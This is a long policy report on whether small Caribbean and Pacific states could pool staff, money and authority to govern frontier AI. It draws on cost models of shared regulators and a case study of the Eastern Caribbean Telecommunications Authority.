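# Can small states pool capacity to govern advanced AI they do not build?

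## What small states lack, and what governing AI requires

Small states are, by the most common convention, countries with 1.5 million people or fewer. They use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that a few companies build in a few large countries, and most lack the staff, money and market size to regulate those companies alone. One response is pooling, in which several states share staff, money, information, purchasing or legal authority to do a task together. Small states have pooled other public work for decades, including telecommunications regulation, banking supervision and fisheries licensing. Governments in the Caribbean and the Pacific are now considering whether to do the same for AI.

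### Small states and their regional bodies

The World Bank and the Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries that are mostly former British territories, both define small states using a population threshold of 1.5 million, but neither applies it strictly. The Bank's Small States Forum has 50 members, according to the World Bank's *Small States Update* (2025), and ten of them are slightly above the threshold but face similar problems. The Forum includes Botswana, Namibia and Jamaica, which has a little under three million people. The Commonwealth also counts Papua New Guinea, which has around ten million people, as a small state. The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission's *Small Commonwealth States* lists 32 small members, while the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Stronger Together* (2026) lists 33.

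Scholars have argued over the definition of a small state for half a century. Thorhallsson (2018), in *Studying small states*, found cut-offs in the literature ranging from one million to 15 million people. Godfrey Baldacchino and Anders Wivel, editors of the *Handbook on the Politics of Small States*, reject any fixed number. According to a review of the book in the journal The Round Table, they define small states by their limited capacity and their position as "the weaker part in an asymmetric relationship". Tom Long (2017), in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, would drop the category. He points out that Mexico is hardly small, yet it is the weaker party in its dealings with the United States. He adds that the stronger party does not always get its way, because the weaker one may care more about the matter and give it more attention.

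Easterly and Kraay's *Small States, Small Problems?* compared small states with others in the same regions and found that the small ones were richer per person and grew no more slowly, although their growth was more volatile. This is a good reason not to equate smallness with poverty. The finding is less relevant to regulation, because a regulator needs a minimum number of specialists however few citizens it serves, and even a rich country of 300,000 people has few to recruit from. Long's view fits AI better than a head count does, because Jamaica and Barbados look much alike to a company with hundreds of millions of users, though Jamaica has about ten times the population. The 1.5 million threshold is still the practical one because the statistics are based on it.

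Most of the small states in the Caribbean and the Pacific already belong to a regional body. The largest in the Caribbean is the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a political and trade bloc of fifteen members that range from Haiti to the tiny British territory of Montserrat. Its seven least populous members also form the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, a closer economic union whose members can adopt common laws in certain fields. The region also has an intergovernmental body for communications technology, the Caribbean Telecommunications Union. A task force of more than 35 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society produced the Union's *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean* (2026). In the Pacific, the main political body is the Pacific Islands Forum, whose 18 members include Australia and New Zealand, which are far richer than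 the rest.

### Frontier AI and its users

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text and computer code, interpret images, answer questions about medicine or law and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numerical values on thousands of specialised chips until its outputs are good. The expense keeps the number of developers small. The leaders are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, calls a handful of countries "model makers" and the others "model takers".

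Using a model takes almost none of this. The developer runs it in its own data centres and sells access over the internet, so a customer needs only a connection. Other companies also build the model into their own products. A ministry in Tonga can start using a new model on the same day as a bank in New York.

The Caribbean has many such users. About 75% of people in its small island states were online in 2023, according to figures collected by the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, and Latin America and the Caribbean together account for 14% of the world's visits to AI services. Jamaica has around 60,000 jobs in call centres and outsourced office work, much of it the routine kind that AI can most easily take over. *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future* (2026), an article by two UN Development Programme officials, reports that Kiribati recovers about US$2 million a year in illegal-fishing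 fines with the help of satellites and AI, and that clinics in Nauru and Vanuatu use AI in diagnosis. Not all of these are frontier systems, but each can affect a country where its developer has no office, staff or property.

### The four tasks of governing AI

Governing AI consists of four tasks: finding out what a system does, setting rules for it, making companies comply, and influencing rules made abroad. These tasks require different resources, so a government may be able to do one well and another not at all.

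Governments find out what an AI system does through evaluation, the structured testing of a model for abilities, failures and dangerous behaviour. Several have created public AI safety institutes to test advanced models and study their risks. Australia, New Zealand and Kenya belong to the international network of these institutes. Evaluation requires computing power, specialists whom technology companies also want to hire, and often the developer's cooperation, especially if testers want to see a model before its release. Small states cannot rely entirely on larger ones to do this work, because some failures are local. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union reports that speech and language models perform measurably worse on Caribbean English and Caribbean Creoles. Testers in London or Washington have little reason to look for this problem.

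Small states can pass AI rules more easily than they can apply them. Tuvalu's parliament has the same legal right to pass an AI law as the United States Congress, and it can borrow the text. The task force calls this "copy-paste governance" and warns against it, because the resulting laws match international principles on paper but nobody has the staff to apply them. Few small states have got even that far. In early 2026 the task force could not confirm an adopted national AI strategy in any CARICOM member. For ten of the fifteen, it found no reported strategy and no reported readiness assessment by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Most Pacific island governments have no AI strategy, according to Iida and colleagues. Fiji plans to publish one in 2027, while Tonga and the Solomon Islands cover AI within broader digital plans.

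A government's ability to make a company comply depends on what the company stands to lose. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to monitor and disclose risks, with fines of up to US$1 million. California can collect these fines because leading developers have their headquarters there. A regulator in Dominica lacks that advantage. Its main option is to set an access condition, a requirement that a foreign company must meet before it may sell or operate in the country. If meeting the condition costs more than the market is worth, the company may leave, and citizens would lose the service. A ministry can also refuse to buy a system whose supplier will not answer its questions, though this gives the government less influence.

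Small states have reason to influence rules made abroad because those rules reach them anyway, through trade agreements, other countries' data laws and companies' terms of service. Influencing them takes diplomats with the time to follow technical negotiations. Thorhallsson notes that a small population limits both the number of diplomats and the range of their skills, and he lists weak bargaining power among the other handicaps. He also reports that small states have won influence in international organisations by concentrating on a few core interests, drawing on the secretariat's expertise and cultivating a reputation as honest brokers. The venues for AI are new. Governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

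### How wide the gap is

The most convenient measure is the index by Iida and colleagues, who scored 195 governments on 69 indicators. Jamaica comes 99th, the best place in CARICOM. The bloc's other members run from Trinidad and Tobago at 120th to Haiti at 190th, and Montserrat does not appear at all. In the Pacific, Fiji is 108th and the other island states fall between 132nd and 177th. (An edition of December 2025 had Jamaica at 93rd and Haiti at 189th. Oxford Insights replaced it in January 2026 because it contained incorrect scores, though the old ranks still circulate, including in the Caribbean task force's report.)

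The underlying scores, shown in the table out of 100, are more informative than the ranks. Policy capacity covers a government's ability to design and carry out AI policy, governance covers its principles and safeguards, and infrastructure covers computing, connectivity and data.

| Country | Rank | Policy capacity | Governance | AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 21 | 96 | 90 | 54 |
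| Malta | 39 | 77 | 88 | 52 |
| Jamaica | 99 | 50 | 65 | 41 |
| Fiji | 108 | 16 | 27 | 38 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 120 | 23 | 41 | 47 |
| Barbados | 155 | 16 | 41 | 35 |
| Tuvalu | 169 | 0 | 2 | 39 |
| Grenada | 176 | 0 | 20 | 32 |
| Haiti | 190 | 12 | 13 | 18 |

Tuvalu is 13 points behind Malta on infrastructure and 86 points behind on governance. The island states are short of computers and cables, but they have a much larger shortage of government capacity directed at AI.

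Estonia and Malta rank well with fewer than 1.5 million people each, so small size alone does not explain a low rank. Both are fairly rich and belong to the European Union, which writes AI law for its members, as are and do Luxembourg (33rd) and Cyprus (47th). Iceland (44th) and Bahrain (48th) do well outside the Union, as does Singapore (7th), which has about six million people. Money and deliberate policy evidently matter a lot, but joint regulation may also help, since so many of the best-placed small states already do much of their regulating that way.

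These scores are a limited guide to whether a government could examine a frontier model or discipline the company behind it, because Iida and colleagues ask the broader question of how well a government can harness AI for the public's benefit. The scores also depend heavily on published documents. Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th in the year it published what the index counts as an AI strategy, although the scoring method also changed that year, so the two ranks are not strictly comparable. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union lists Jamaica as having published a policy direction, with no adopted strategy confirmed. Grenada's zero probably means that there was little on paper to score, and it does not mean that the government has no competent officials.

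No Caribbean state appears by name in the main public datasets on supercomputers and large AI computing clusters, which typically list a few leading countries and group the rest together. The task force considers this worse than a low rank, because planners and investors can at least use a low rank, and it wants the region to make itself visible in the data. It does not want the region to build frontier-scale computing, which it calls neither feasible nor necessary. Governing AI does not seem to require computing on that scale either, since testing a model takes far less computing than training one.

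Small states are also short of money. The Commonwealth Secretariat cites a World Bank count from September 2025 in which 11 of 37 small island developing states were in debt distress or at high risk of it. A finance minister in that position will be reluctant to pay for a national AI regulator.

### Forms of pooling

States can pool lightly or heavily, depending on how much freedom each gives up. From the lightest form to the heaviest:

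1. Sharing information. Regulators exchange incident reports, test results and draft laws.
2. Sharing staff and money. Members pay for a joint unit that advises all of them, and each government still decides for itself.
3. Regulatory reliance. One regulator uses another's assessment in reaching its own decision and stays responsible for that decision.
4. Setting joint conditions. Members adopt the same access conditions or purchasing terms, so that a company faces one set of demands instead of fifteen.
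5. Negotiating as a bloc. Members agree on one position and one negotiator, and give up the chance of a better separate deal.
6. Delegating authority. Members hand a shared institution the power to make decisions that bind them.

Outside money is sometimes available for joint projects. Across two recent funding rounds of the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for poorer countries, small states put about US$457 million of their own allocations into regional projects and drew a further US$1.09 billion from a special regional window. Some of the money supported transport and coastal economies. It is unknown whether lenders would be as generous towards a regulator.

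Pooling should help most where the obstacle is a shortage of specialists, because one team can test a model for fifteen governments with little more effort than for one. Small market size is harder to overcome by pooling. The English-speaking and Dutch-speaking Caribbean has about 7.1 million people, against some 450 million in the European Union, so a company that can ignore Barbados may be able to ignore the whole group. Pooling also faces an implementation gap between what a regional body decides and what its members put into law and practice. The question for each form of pooling is therefore which of the four tasks it allows small states to do that none could do alone, and whether members keep funding it and enacting its decisions in the years after they sign.

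## When a shared regulator costs less than separate ones

### Fixed costs and small populations

Like a bank supervisor, an AI regulator needs lawyers, software and an office before its first inspection, along with people who can test models in place of bank examiners. These fixed costs hardly change with the number of citizens a regulator serves, so the cost per person is highest in the smallest states. If the smallest workable AI unit cost US$900,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, that would be about a quarter of a cent for each resident of the United States, 30 cents in Jamaica and US$90 in Tuvalu, which has around 10,000 people.

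In Mulligan and Shleifer's model in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation* (2005), regulation is worth its fixed cost only if it affects enough people, so populous places should regulate more. An earlier version, *Population and Regulation* (2002), found evidence consistent with this. More populous American states have more pages of legislation and adopted particular laws earlier in their history, and more populous countries tended to regulate labour and new businesses more. *Population predicts regulation* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, found the same pattern in Australian states and Canadian provinces, and noted that the United States has about ten times Canada's population and about ten times as many regulations.

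Marginal Revolution also offers two explanations that do not involve fixed costs. Larger places may have more problems worth regulating, or people harmed by a regulation may find it harder to organise against it in a large population. Both could account for part of the American pattern. The first is less convincing for AI, because Dominica receives the same models as New York.

Mulligan and Shleifer expect more regulation where an existing institution can add a rule at little extra cost. This is a reason for small states to place AI work in a regional body that already has accountants and a legal team rather than create a new one.

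### The cost of sharing a rule

If fixed costs were the only consideration, a single world regulator would be cheapest. In *On the Number and Size of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore (1997) describe a similar tradeoff for countries. Public services cost less per head in a large country, but a larger population includes more people whom the common laws do not suit. They argue that this disagreement has kept the world from merging into a few large countries. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, points out that different tastes in private goods do not cause this problem, because a shop can stock several kinds of bread, while a country's citizens all have to live under one legal system.

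*The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore 2012) gives an example with three regions of equal population, North, Centre and South. The fixed cost of government is *f* per person if a region governs itself and *f*/3 if all three unite, so union saves each person 2*f*/3. The united country adopts the Centre's preferred laws, because a majority would vote down either alternative. These laws suit people in North and South less well than their own would, a loss worth *h* to each of them. They vote for union only if the saving is at least as large as the loss, which requires *h*/*f* to be no more than 2/3. But the Centre also saves 2*f*/3 and loses nothing, so union benefits the three regions together until *h*/*f* reaches 1. When the ratio is between 2/3 and 1, North and South vote to leave a union that benefits the group as a whole.

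The Centre could prevent this by paying the others to stay. In the example, each person in the Centre would pay 2*h*/3, and each person in North and South would receive *h*/3. Spolaore finds that such payments are rare in practice. Nobody can measure the loss reliably, and regions have reason to doubt that the payments will continue once they have joined. A shared regulator that charged lower fees to the members its rules suited worst would have the same difficulty, since every member would have a reason to exaggerate its objections.

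Andriamananjara and Schiff applied similar reasoning to very small countries that negotiate together. They set out their model in *Regional groupings among microstates* (1998) and in a journal article, *Regional Cooperation among Microstates* (2001). Schiff (2010), in *Small State Regional Cooperation, South-South and South-North Migration, and International Trade*, gives a fuller version. The benefit to each member, for each issue under negotiation, is

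*B*(*n*) = *R*(*n*) − *x*/*n* − *C*(*n*)

where *n* is the number of members. *R* is what a member gains from the talks. It rises with the size of the group because larger groups bargain better, but each new member adds less than the one before. The cost of negotiating abroad is *x*, which the members split. *C* is the cost of reaching a common position among themselves, and it rises faster and faster as the group grows. *C* is also higher the more the members differ, and lower the more issues they handle together. The best size is the point at which one more member would reduce the average benefit. Groups should therefore be larger when negotiations are expensive, when there are many issues and when members are alike.

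Schiff shows that the size of the group also depends on the rules for joining. If newcomers pay nothing, existing members stop admitting states once their own average benefit peaks, even though outsiders would still gain by joining. An entry fee makes it worthwhile to admit more of them. If any state may join freely, the group grows until its members do no better than they would alone. The paper's example is CARICOM, which it describes as having limited effects on trade but allowing its members to share negotiators and take joint positions towards larger countries. A regulator that only tests and advises would gain little from the bargaining term *R*, so its members would benefit mainly by splitting the cost.

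### A worked example

Without the bargaining gain, the two arguments reduce to one formula for what each member of a shared regulator pays:

cost per member = *F*/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1) + *d*(*n* − 1)

*F* is the regulator's fixed cost, *c* is what a member spends to reach agreement with each of the others, and *d* is the harm a member suffers, per other member, because the common rule fits it imperfectly. With one member, the second and third terms are zero.

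The numbers below are invented. Suppose *F* is US$900,000 a year and the regulator might do two jobs. The first is testing AI models. Members want nearly the same thing from this, so *c* is US$3,000 and *d* is US$1,000. The second is writing a rule on when companies may replace workers with AI. Members disagree about this, so *c* is US$6,000 and *d* is US$30,000. The table gives the yearly cost to each member in thousands of US dollars.

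| Job | Members | Share of fixed cost | Reaching agreement | Imperfect fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either job | 1 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Testing models | 5 | 180 | 12 | 4 | 196 |
| Testing models | 15 | 60 | 42 | 14 | 116 |
| Rule on jobs | 5 | 180 | 24 | 120 | 324 |
| Rule on jobs | 15 | 60 | 84 | 420 | 564 |

Testing keeps getting cheaper for each member as the group grows to fifteen. The rule on jobs is cheapest with five members, so fifteen states would do better to form three groups of five than one group of fifteen. But even in a group of fifteen, each member pays less than it would alone, and this holds until the group reaches 25 members, where *n* = *F*/(*c* + *d*).

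Adding a member saves money only while each existing member's saving on the fixed cost exceeds the extra cost of agreement and imperfect fit. When a group grows from *n* to *n* + 1, each existing member's share of the fixed cost *F* falls by *F*/(*n*(*n* + 1)). Going from five members to six saves each of them US$30,000, which is more than the US$4,000 that another member adds in testing but less than the US$36,000 that it adds to the rule on jobs. For testing, a sixteenth member would save the others US$3,750 each but cost them US$4,000 each.

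The savings from each additional member shrink quickly. The second member saves its partner US$450,000, while the fifteenth saves each of the others less than US$4,300. A regional body gets most of the financial benefit from its first few members, so bringing in the last reluctant states may not be worth years of negotiation.

The formula favors large groups in some respects. Its coordination costs rise linearly, whereas they accelerate in Schiff's model. It also splits the bill equally, so Montserrat pays as much as Jamaica, while a real body would probably charge by income or population. Most importantly, it holds *F* at US$900,000 however many countries the regulator serves, but the staff will have to grow if fifteen members ask for fifteen sets of advice.

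### How large the savings are in practice

Schüler and Heinemann (2005), in *The Costs of Supervisory Fragmentation in Europe*, estimated that a 1% increase in a banking supervisor's output raises its costs by only about 0.5%. At that rate, merging two equal supervisors would cut their combined costs by about 29%. For Europe, Schüler and Heinemann predicted a smaller saving of around 15% from a cost-efficient common framework.

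Using the 0.5% figure in the example reduces the savings from pooling. Fifteen members would need a budget almost four times that of a single-country unit, and each would pay about US$288,000 for testing, including coordination and imperfect fit, compared with US$116,000 under the simple formula. Five members would still be the cheapest group for the rule on jobs, but each would save about US$350,000 a year compared with acting alone, down from US$576,000. The real savings for small states probably lie between the two estimates, because European bank supervisors were already large organisations, whereas a small state that needs a few hours of expert work a year still has to hire a full-time expert.

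Studies of government as a whole are less helpful. *Openness, Country Size and Government* (Alesina and Wacziarg, 1998) found that public consumption takes up a larger share of the economy in smaller countries, as one would expect if fixed costs are spread over fewer people. *Is there a size premium for nations?* (Damijan, Damijan and Parcero, 2024) reached a similar result using data on about 200 countries over 50 years. It also found that small countries seem to pay more per person for essential public goods and to get less in health and education for the money.

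Others dispute the link. Ram, in *Openness, country size, and government size*, used data on more than 150 countries over 41 years and found the same pattern in a simple comparison of countries, but it largely disappeared once he allowed for lasting differences between them. Krieger and Meierrieks (2019), in *Population size and the size of government*, argue that earlier work used the wrong statistical methods. Population and government spending both rose for decades, and two rising series can appear related when they are not. After correcting for this in data on 130 countries from 1970 to 2014, they found that a larger population goes with a larger government in the long run. They suggest that the costs of crowding, crime, conflict and disagreement outweigh the savings from scale.

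This dispute matters less for regulators than it may seem. Much government spending goes on teachers, nurses and police officers, whose numbers rise roughly in line with the population. Spending totals could therefore show no economies of scale even if a laboratory or a team of model testers had very large ones. Damijan and colleagues sort countries into five size classes instead of assuming a smooth effect of size, because some services come only in large units. Their examples include monitoring national airspace, which is prohibitively expensive for the smallest states.

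Evidence from the Pacific also suggests that the main problem is a shortage of specialists. *Small isn't always beautiful* (Haque, Knight and Jayasuriya, 2013) examined how governments there manage public money and found that small countries lagged behind others in the work that needs specialist skills. It concluded that training could supply some of these skills, but that governments would have to keep importing others over the long term. The paper was about accountants and budget officers, who are much easier to find than people who can evaluate a frontier model. *Public sectors in the Pacific Islands*, a 2014 World Bank working paper, disputes the common view that Pacific governments are too big. If it is right, small states have little to gain from cutting staff elsewhere to pay for specialists.

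### Which AI rules suit a shared regulator

Pooling should therefore be most worthwhile for technical work that needs rare skills and on which members want the same answer, and least worthwhile for rules that leave some members better off and others worse off. AI governance includes both.

The case for a shared regulator is clearest for testing. A developer generally serves the same model to every country in a region, so if a test in Saint Lucia finds that the model gives dangerous medical advice, the result also applies in Grenada, and no government wants its citizens to receive such advice. A shared register of AI failures has the same advantage, because each member learns from the others' accidents. Members' language needs are similar but not identical. English-speaking islands could share one set of tests for Caribbean English and accept some loss of accuracy on local Creoles, but those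 tests would be of little use to Haiti, which speaks French and a French-based Creole, or to Suriname, where the official language is Dutch.

A shared regulator is harder to justify where governments want different rules. On employment, Jamaica might want to slow the replacement of its call-centre workers, or to help the companies that employ them adopt AI before competitors do, while Montserrat has no comparable industry to protect. Governments also differ on how much surveillance, such as police use of facial recognition, they will accept in exchange for less crime. Most CARICOM members inherited English common law, but Haiti and Suriname have civil-law systems, so a single text on who pays when an AI system causes harm would need a lot of rewriting. RSM Discovery (2018), a research magazine of the Rotterdam School of Management, describes the same obstacles to common banking rules in Europe,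 where countries differ in their laws, in how much their economies depend on banks and in their tolerance for risk.

Many AI rules require regulators to measure how well a system performs and decide what performance is acceptable. In a hypothetical case, a shared team might find that a speech-recognition system misunderstands 8% of what Barbadian patients say. Whether a hospital should accept that error rate depends on whether patients would otherwise have a nurse with time to listen or a long wait, which varies from island to island. States could share the testing and each set their own threshold.

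*International Unions* (Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, 2005) gives a reason to specify in the founding agreement which tasks are shared. In its model, if members leave the list of common policies open, the majority later centralises everything, and states with unusual preferences foresee this and stay out. If members first commit to a limited list, the union is at least as large, and a majority of its members prefer it. An AI body whose treaty limited it to testing and incident reports could probably attract governments that would refuse to join a general AI regulator.

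The model also assumes that only members benefit, which is doubtful for AI testing. Once a shared unit publishes its results, any government can read them without paying, and a finance minister may reasonably ask why the country should subscribe. Members would need to receive something that outsiders cannot get, such as advice on a contract a ministry is about to sign.

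## Telecommunications: one advisory regulator for five island states

Five eastern Caribbean states share a telecommunications regulator that mostly gives advice. Dominica, Grenada, Saint Lucia, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Vincent and the Grenadines, all members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), have about half a million people between them. In May 2000 they signed a treaty creating the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL). According to the World Bank's *Telecommunications reform in the OECS*, it was the first regional telecommunications regulator in the world. But Hector Fontenelle (2024), ECTEL's director of economics and finance, called it a "regional regulatory advisory body", and national governments still issue the licences.

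### Who recommends and who decides

The five telecommunications ministers form ECTEL's council, which meets at least once a year, sets policy and approves the budget by majority vote. Below the council, a board with one member from each state oversees the directorate, a permanent office in Saint Lucia where engineers, economists and lawyers do the analysis. Each country also keeps its own National Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (NTRC), which deals with the companies, and its minister grants the licences.

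The treaty text in the Parliament of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority Treaty Act* (2000) lists 18 functions for ECTEL. Twelve involve making recommendations on matters such as licence terms, prices and technical standards. ECTEL is more directly responsible for radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile networks, broadcasters and satellites use. It plans and manages the spectrum for all five states, although ministers sign the authorisations.

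Members promise to take "all appropriate measures" to carry out ECTEL's recommendations, but the treaty sets no deadline. One member could take another to arbitration, but that would be a drastic response to a neighbour's late regulation. The treaty's only penalty is that a state owing more than a year's contributions can lose its vote. Any member can leave on 12 months' notice.

A government gives up very little under these terms, and the five agreed on them quickly. They began reforming their telecommunications laws together in 1998 and had a treaty two years later. Even so, Antigua and Barbuda, a fellow OECS member, stayed out, and ICT Pulse (2012), a Caribbean technology blog, described it as unlikely to join in the foreseeable future.

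### One licence application

Suppose a company wants to run a mobile network in Saint Lucia. It needs an individual licence, which sets terms for that company alone. (Simpler services can use a class licence with standard terms, which the national authorities handle without ECTEL.) Saint Lucia's law, as its Attorney General's Chambers publishes it, and the treaty together lay down these steps:

1. The company sends its application and a fee to Saint Lucia's national commission.
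2. The commission passes the application to ECTEL immediately.
3. The directorate checks whether the company meets the technical and financial requirements. ECTEL then recommends a decision and can propose terms, such as a duty to serve places that are expensive to reach.
4. The commission sends the application and ECTEL's recommendation to the minister.
5. The minister grants or refuses the licence.
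6. The company also applies for radio frequencies. ECTEL reviews this request too, and the minister again has the final say.

Once the network is running, ECTEL and the commission check that the company keeps to the terms of its licence. If it does not, ECTEL can recommend that the government suspend or revoke the licence.

New individual licences are rare. ECTEL (2015) recorded one for 2009–10, which allowed a company called Patwa to offer mobile and internet services in Saint Lucia. Another ECTEL (2015) board report recorded no recommendations for new individual licences for the previous year, but 42 for frequencies. The directorate made 67 frequency recommendations in the 2015 financial year and 58 in 2016.

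The arrangement gives each country access to people it could not easily employ. The *NTRC Annual Report 2025* (NTRC SVG, 2025) lists 15 staff, including one intern, at the commission in St Vincent and the Grenadines. They include a spectrum manager, an accountant and a software developer, but nobody with the title of lawyer or economist. ECTEL has both, and all five commissions can consult them. The cost models predict this saving on scarce specialists.

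### Money and staff

ECTEL pays for itself mainly from the fees that companies pay to use spectrum. ECTEL's *Annual Report 2015* (2017) includes audited accounts for that year, in Eastern Caribbean dollars, which have a fixed rate of 2.70 to the US dollar:

| Item, 2015 financial year | EC$ million | US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum fees from all five states | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| Share passed to the five national commissions | 4.3 | 1.6 |
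| ECTEL's own spending | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Staff costs within ECTEL's spending | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The whole system cost a little under US$8 per resident a year. About 40% of the fees went to the national commissions, which received between US$270,000 and US$360,000 each. The shared office therefore supplements the national commissions without replacing them, and members save less than they would by merging everything.

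The directorate's organisation chart for 2015 has about 23 posts, but only about nine are in the technical, economic and legal departments. Others are in accounts, administration and general management. The report describes a staff stretched by a growing number of requests from the commissions and governments. ECTEL's *Annual Report 2016* (2018) cites too few staff, inadequate tools for managing spectrum, and mould at the headquarters, which caused so much absence that productivity fell considerably. These problems affect all five countries because they share the office.

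Membership has been good for government budgets. In 2015 the council returned EC$11 million of accumulated surplus to the five states. Governments also keep the licence fees. In St Vincent these came to EC$4.3 million in 2025, more than the EC$3.7 million that companies there paid for frequencies. Outside money helped at the start, through a World Bank-funded reform project of US$10.2 million, according to *The Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Regulatory Authority* by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

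The income is less secure than it looks. Ministers set the fees in national regulations. NTRC Saint Lucia's *Consultancy on Spectrum Pricing and Management Framework* (2025), a tender notice for ECTEL, says the fee structure has hardly changed since ECTEL began, while the cost of regulating has risen steadily. The fees are also hard to collect. In September 2015 companies owed ECTEL EC$5.6 million, of which its accounts treated EC$3.1 million as doubtful. St Vincent's commission now lists insufficient funding from ECTEL among the threats it faces.

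### The end of the monopoly

Before the reform, the British company Cable and Wireless was the only licensed telephone company in these islands. The governments wanted to build up service industries and thought they needed better telecommunications to do it. In a look back at its first 15 years, ECTEL (2016) recalled that the company threatened to close while the governments were creating the new regulator. *Telecommunications in the Eastern Caribbean*, a scholarly book, lists the Marpin case as one of the pressures for change. In that case, a cable television company in Dominica challenged the monopoly in court. The book also covers the governments' negotiations with Cable and Wireless and the letter of agreement that preceded the end of the monopoly.

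Governments acting together, with a court case in the background, therefore ended the monopoly. ECTEL's part was to make competition work afterwards by reviewing newcomers' applications, writing common rules and recommending limits on what the old monopolist could charge. According to ECTEL's *Retail Tariff Regime Final Determination* (2022), price caps have applied to some of Cable and Wireless's fixed-line services since 2004.

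By 2011 the five states had 130 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, but this fell to 105 by 2016. Fixed broadband subscriptions rose from about 15 to 20 per 100 people over the same five years. Mobile broadband rose from almost none in 2013 to 43 per 100 in 2016, after companies upgraded their networks. On its 25th anniversary, ECTEL (2025) claimed an "exponential fall in prices" for all services but gave no figure. Searchlight (2022), a newspaper in St Vincent, reported that James Fletcher, a former Saint Lucian minister who sat on the council, credited competition with lower prices and better service.

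Prices probably did fall a lot, but that is weak evidence for a shared regulator, because mobile phones became cheap and common in most of the world in those years. Other small islands also reformed without one. *The WTO's telecommunications commitments and the credibility of telecommunications regulatory reforms* (2009) counted five Pacific island states that had recently reformed their telecommunications regulation. The World Bank had recommended the ECTEL model to the Pacific, but ICT Pulse (2015) found no sign that anyone had successfully copied it. The 2009 study suggests that commitments at the World Trade Organization could also help reforms last by discouraging governments from reversing their policies, since national regulators in small islands are vulnerable to political pressure.

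Independent research does little to separate ECTEL's effect from that of competition. van Gorp and Maitland (2009) noted that work on regional telecommunications regulation had mostly covered the European Union, which is far richer and more closely integrated, and had paid little attention to whether members apply the rules. Kessides, Noll and Benjamin argue in *Regionalising Infrastructure Reform in Developing Countries* that regional regulation helps countries overcome shortages of technical expertise. ECTEL fits that argument well, and its staffing supports their argument better than any trend in subscriptions does. Comparing ECTEL's members with Antigua and Barbuda over the same years would be more informative than comparing figures from before and after the reform.

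### Fifteen years on one bill

ECTEL has been reasonably quick with narrow technical rules. It first consulted on minimum standards for service quality in 2005 and adopted them in 2007. Four of the five members had put them into national law by 2009, according to the Digital Regulation Platform's *The ECTEL experience of quality of service regulation* (2020). ECTEL also ran a project to let customers keep their phone numbers when they change companies, using one database contractor for all five countries. Four international companies bid, and a Slovenian one won with the lowest price. The service was due by the end of 2016 but did not reach all members until 2019.

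Replacing the main telecommunications law has gone much worse. The existing acts date from around 2000, and in 2010 the directorate recommended revising them to deal with new technology, competition and licensing. In 2014 a legal committee of the OECS advised that the bill did not fit the ECTEL treaty, so the treaty would have to change first. In 2015 the region's heads of government reconsidered their plan for a separate competition authority, and ECTEL had to put competition rules back into the bill and consult the public again. Saint Lucia and Grenada signed the treaty amendment in July 2018 (ECTEL 2018), and the amendment is dated December 2019.

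The bill then went to five parliaments. St Kitts and Nevis passed it first, in February 2021, according to SKNIS's *St Kitts and Nevis Passes Electronic Communications Bill 2021* (2021). A year later, Searchlight's *ECTEL/NTRC hold 22nd Consultative Forum* (2022) reported that Dominica's bill was with a cabinet subcommittee and Saint Lucia was still finalising its own. St Vincent became the second state to pass it, in October 2022. Its finance minister blamed the delay on the pandemic, a volcanic eruption in 2021 and the start of a World Bank digital project, according to Our Today's *New Telecommunications Act for St Vincent and the Grenadines*.

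By March 2025 three of the five had passed the new law, but the old acts were still in force in all five. ECTEL's *General Agenda* (2025) still listed the bill as an item for the board that September. St Vincent's parliament had voted for the new law three years earlier, but at the end of 2025 the country's commission was still working under the old one and listed it as a weakness.

A minister can usually issue quality standards as technical regulations under an existing act. A new communications act needs cabinet time, legal drafters and a parliamentary majority, all of which are scarce in a small state after a hurricane or an election. ECTEL could draft the bill and press for it, but could not make a government take it up.

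ECTEL's authority is unclear even to the commissions it advises. When it proposed a common method for estimating the costs and benefits of new rules, the commission in St Vincent and the Grenadines (NTRC SVG) asked whether the method would be mandatory or whether each commission could decide when to use it.

### The Cable and Wireless merger

In November 2014 Cable and Wireless announced that it would buy Columbus, which ran the rival Flow network, for about US$3 billion. The deal would combine the two main fixed broadband providers in parts of the region. Digicel, the main mobile competitor, warned of a monopoly in landlines, broadband and cable television in Grenada, Saint Lucia and St Vincent (TechNewsTT, *Digicel calls on ECTEL to clarify its CWC merger position*). Digicel had its own reasons to object, but St Vincent's minister was also worried about competition.

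ECTEL had no power to stop the merger of LIME and Flow, and the companies did not have to apply to it. Searchlight's *ECTEL has no power to stop LIME, Flow merger* (2015) quotes ECTEL's managing director, Embert Charles, telling a public meeting in February 2015, "There is very little we can do". He added that even with the authority, ECTEL would not have had the framework to handle such a merger.

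Neighbours with ordinary national laws did better. TechNewsTT's *Barbados FTC approves CWC merger* (2015) reports that Barbados's competition authority, which had a statutory duty to review the merger, approved it in March 2015 subject to conditions. Digicel's statement describes the conditions as large sales of assets. The Telecommunications Commission's *Acquisition of Columbus Intl by Cable Wireless* (2015) records that the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory with fewer people than any ECTEL member, also received a formal application for approval. Small size was evidently no obstacle to having a say, but the five ECTEL states had never written a merger power into their laws.

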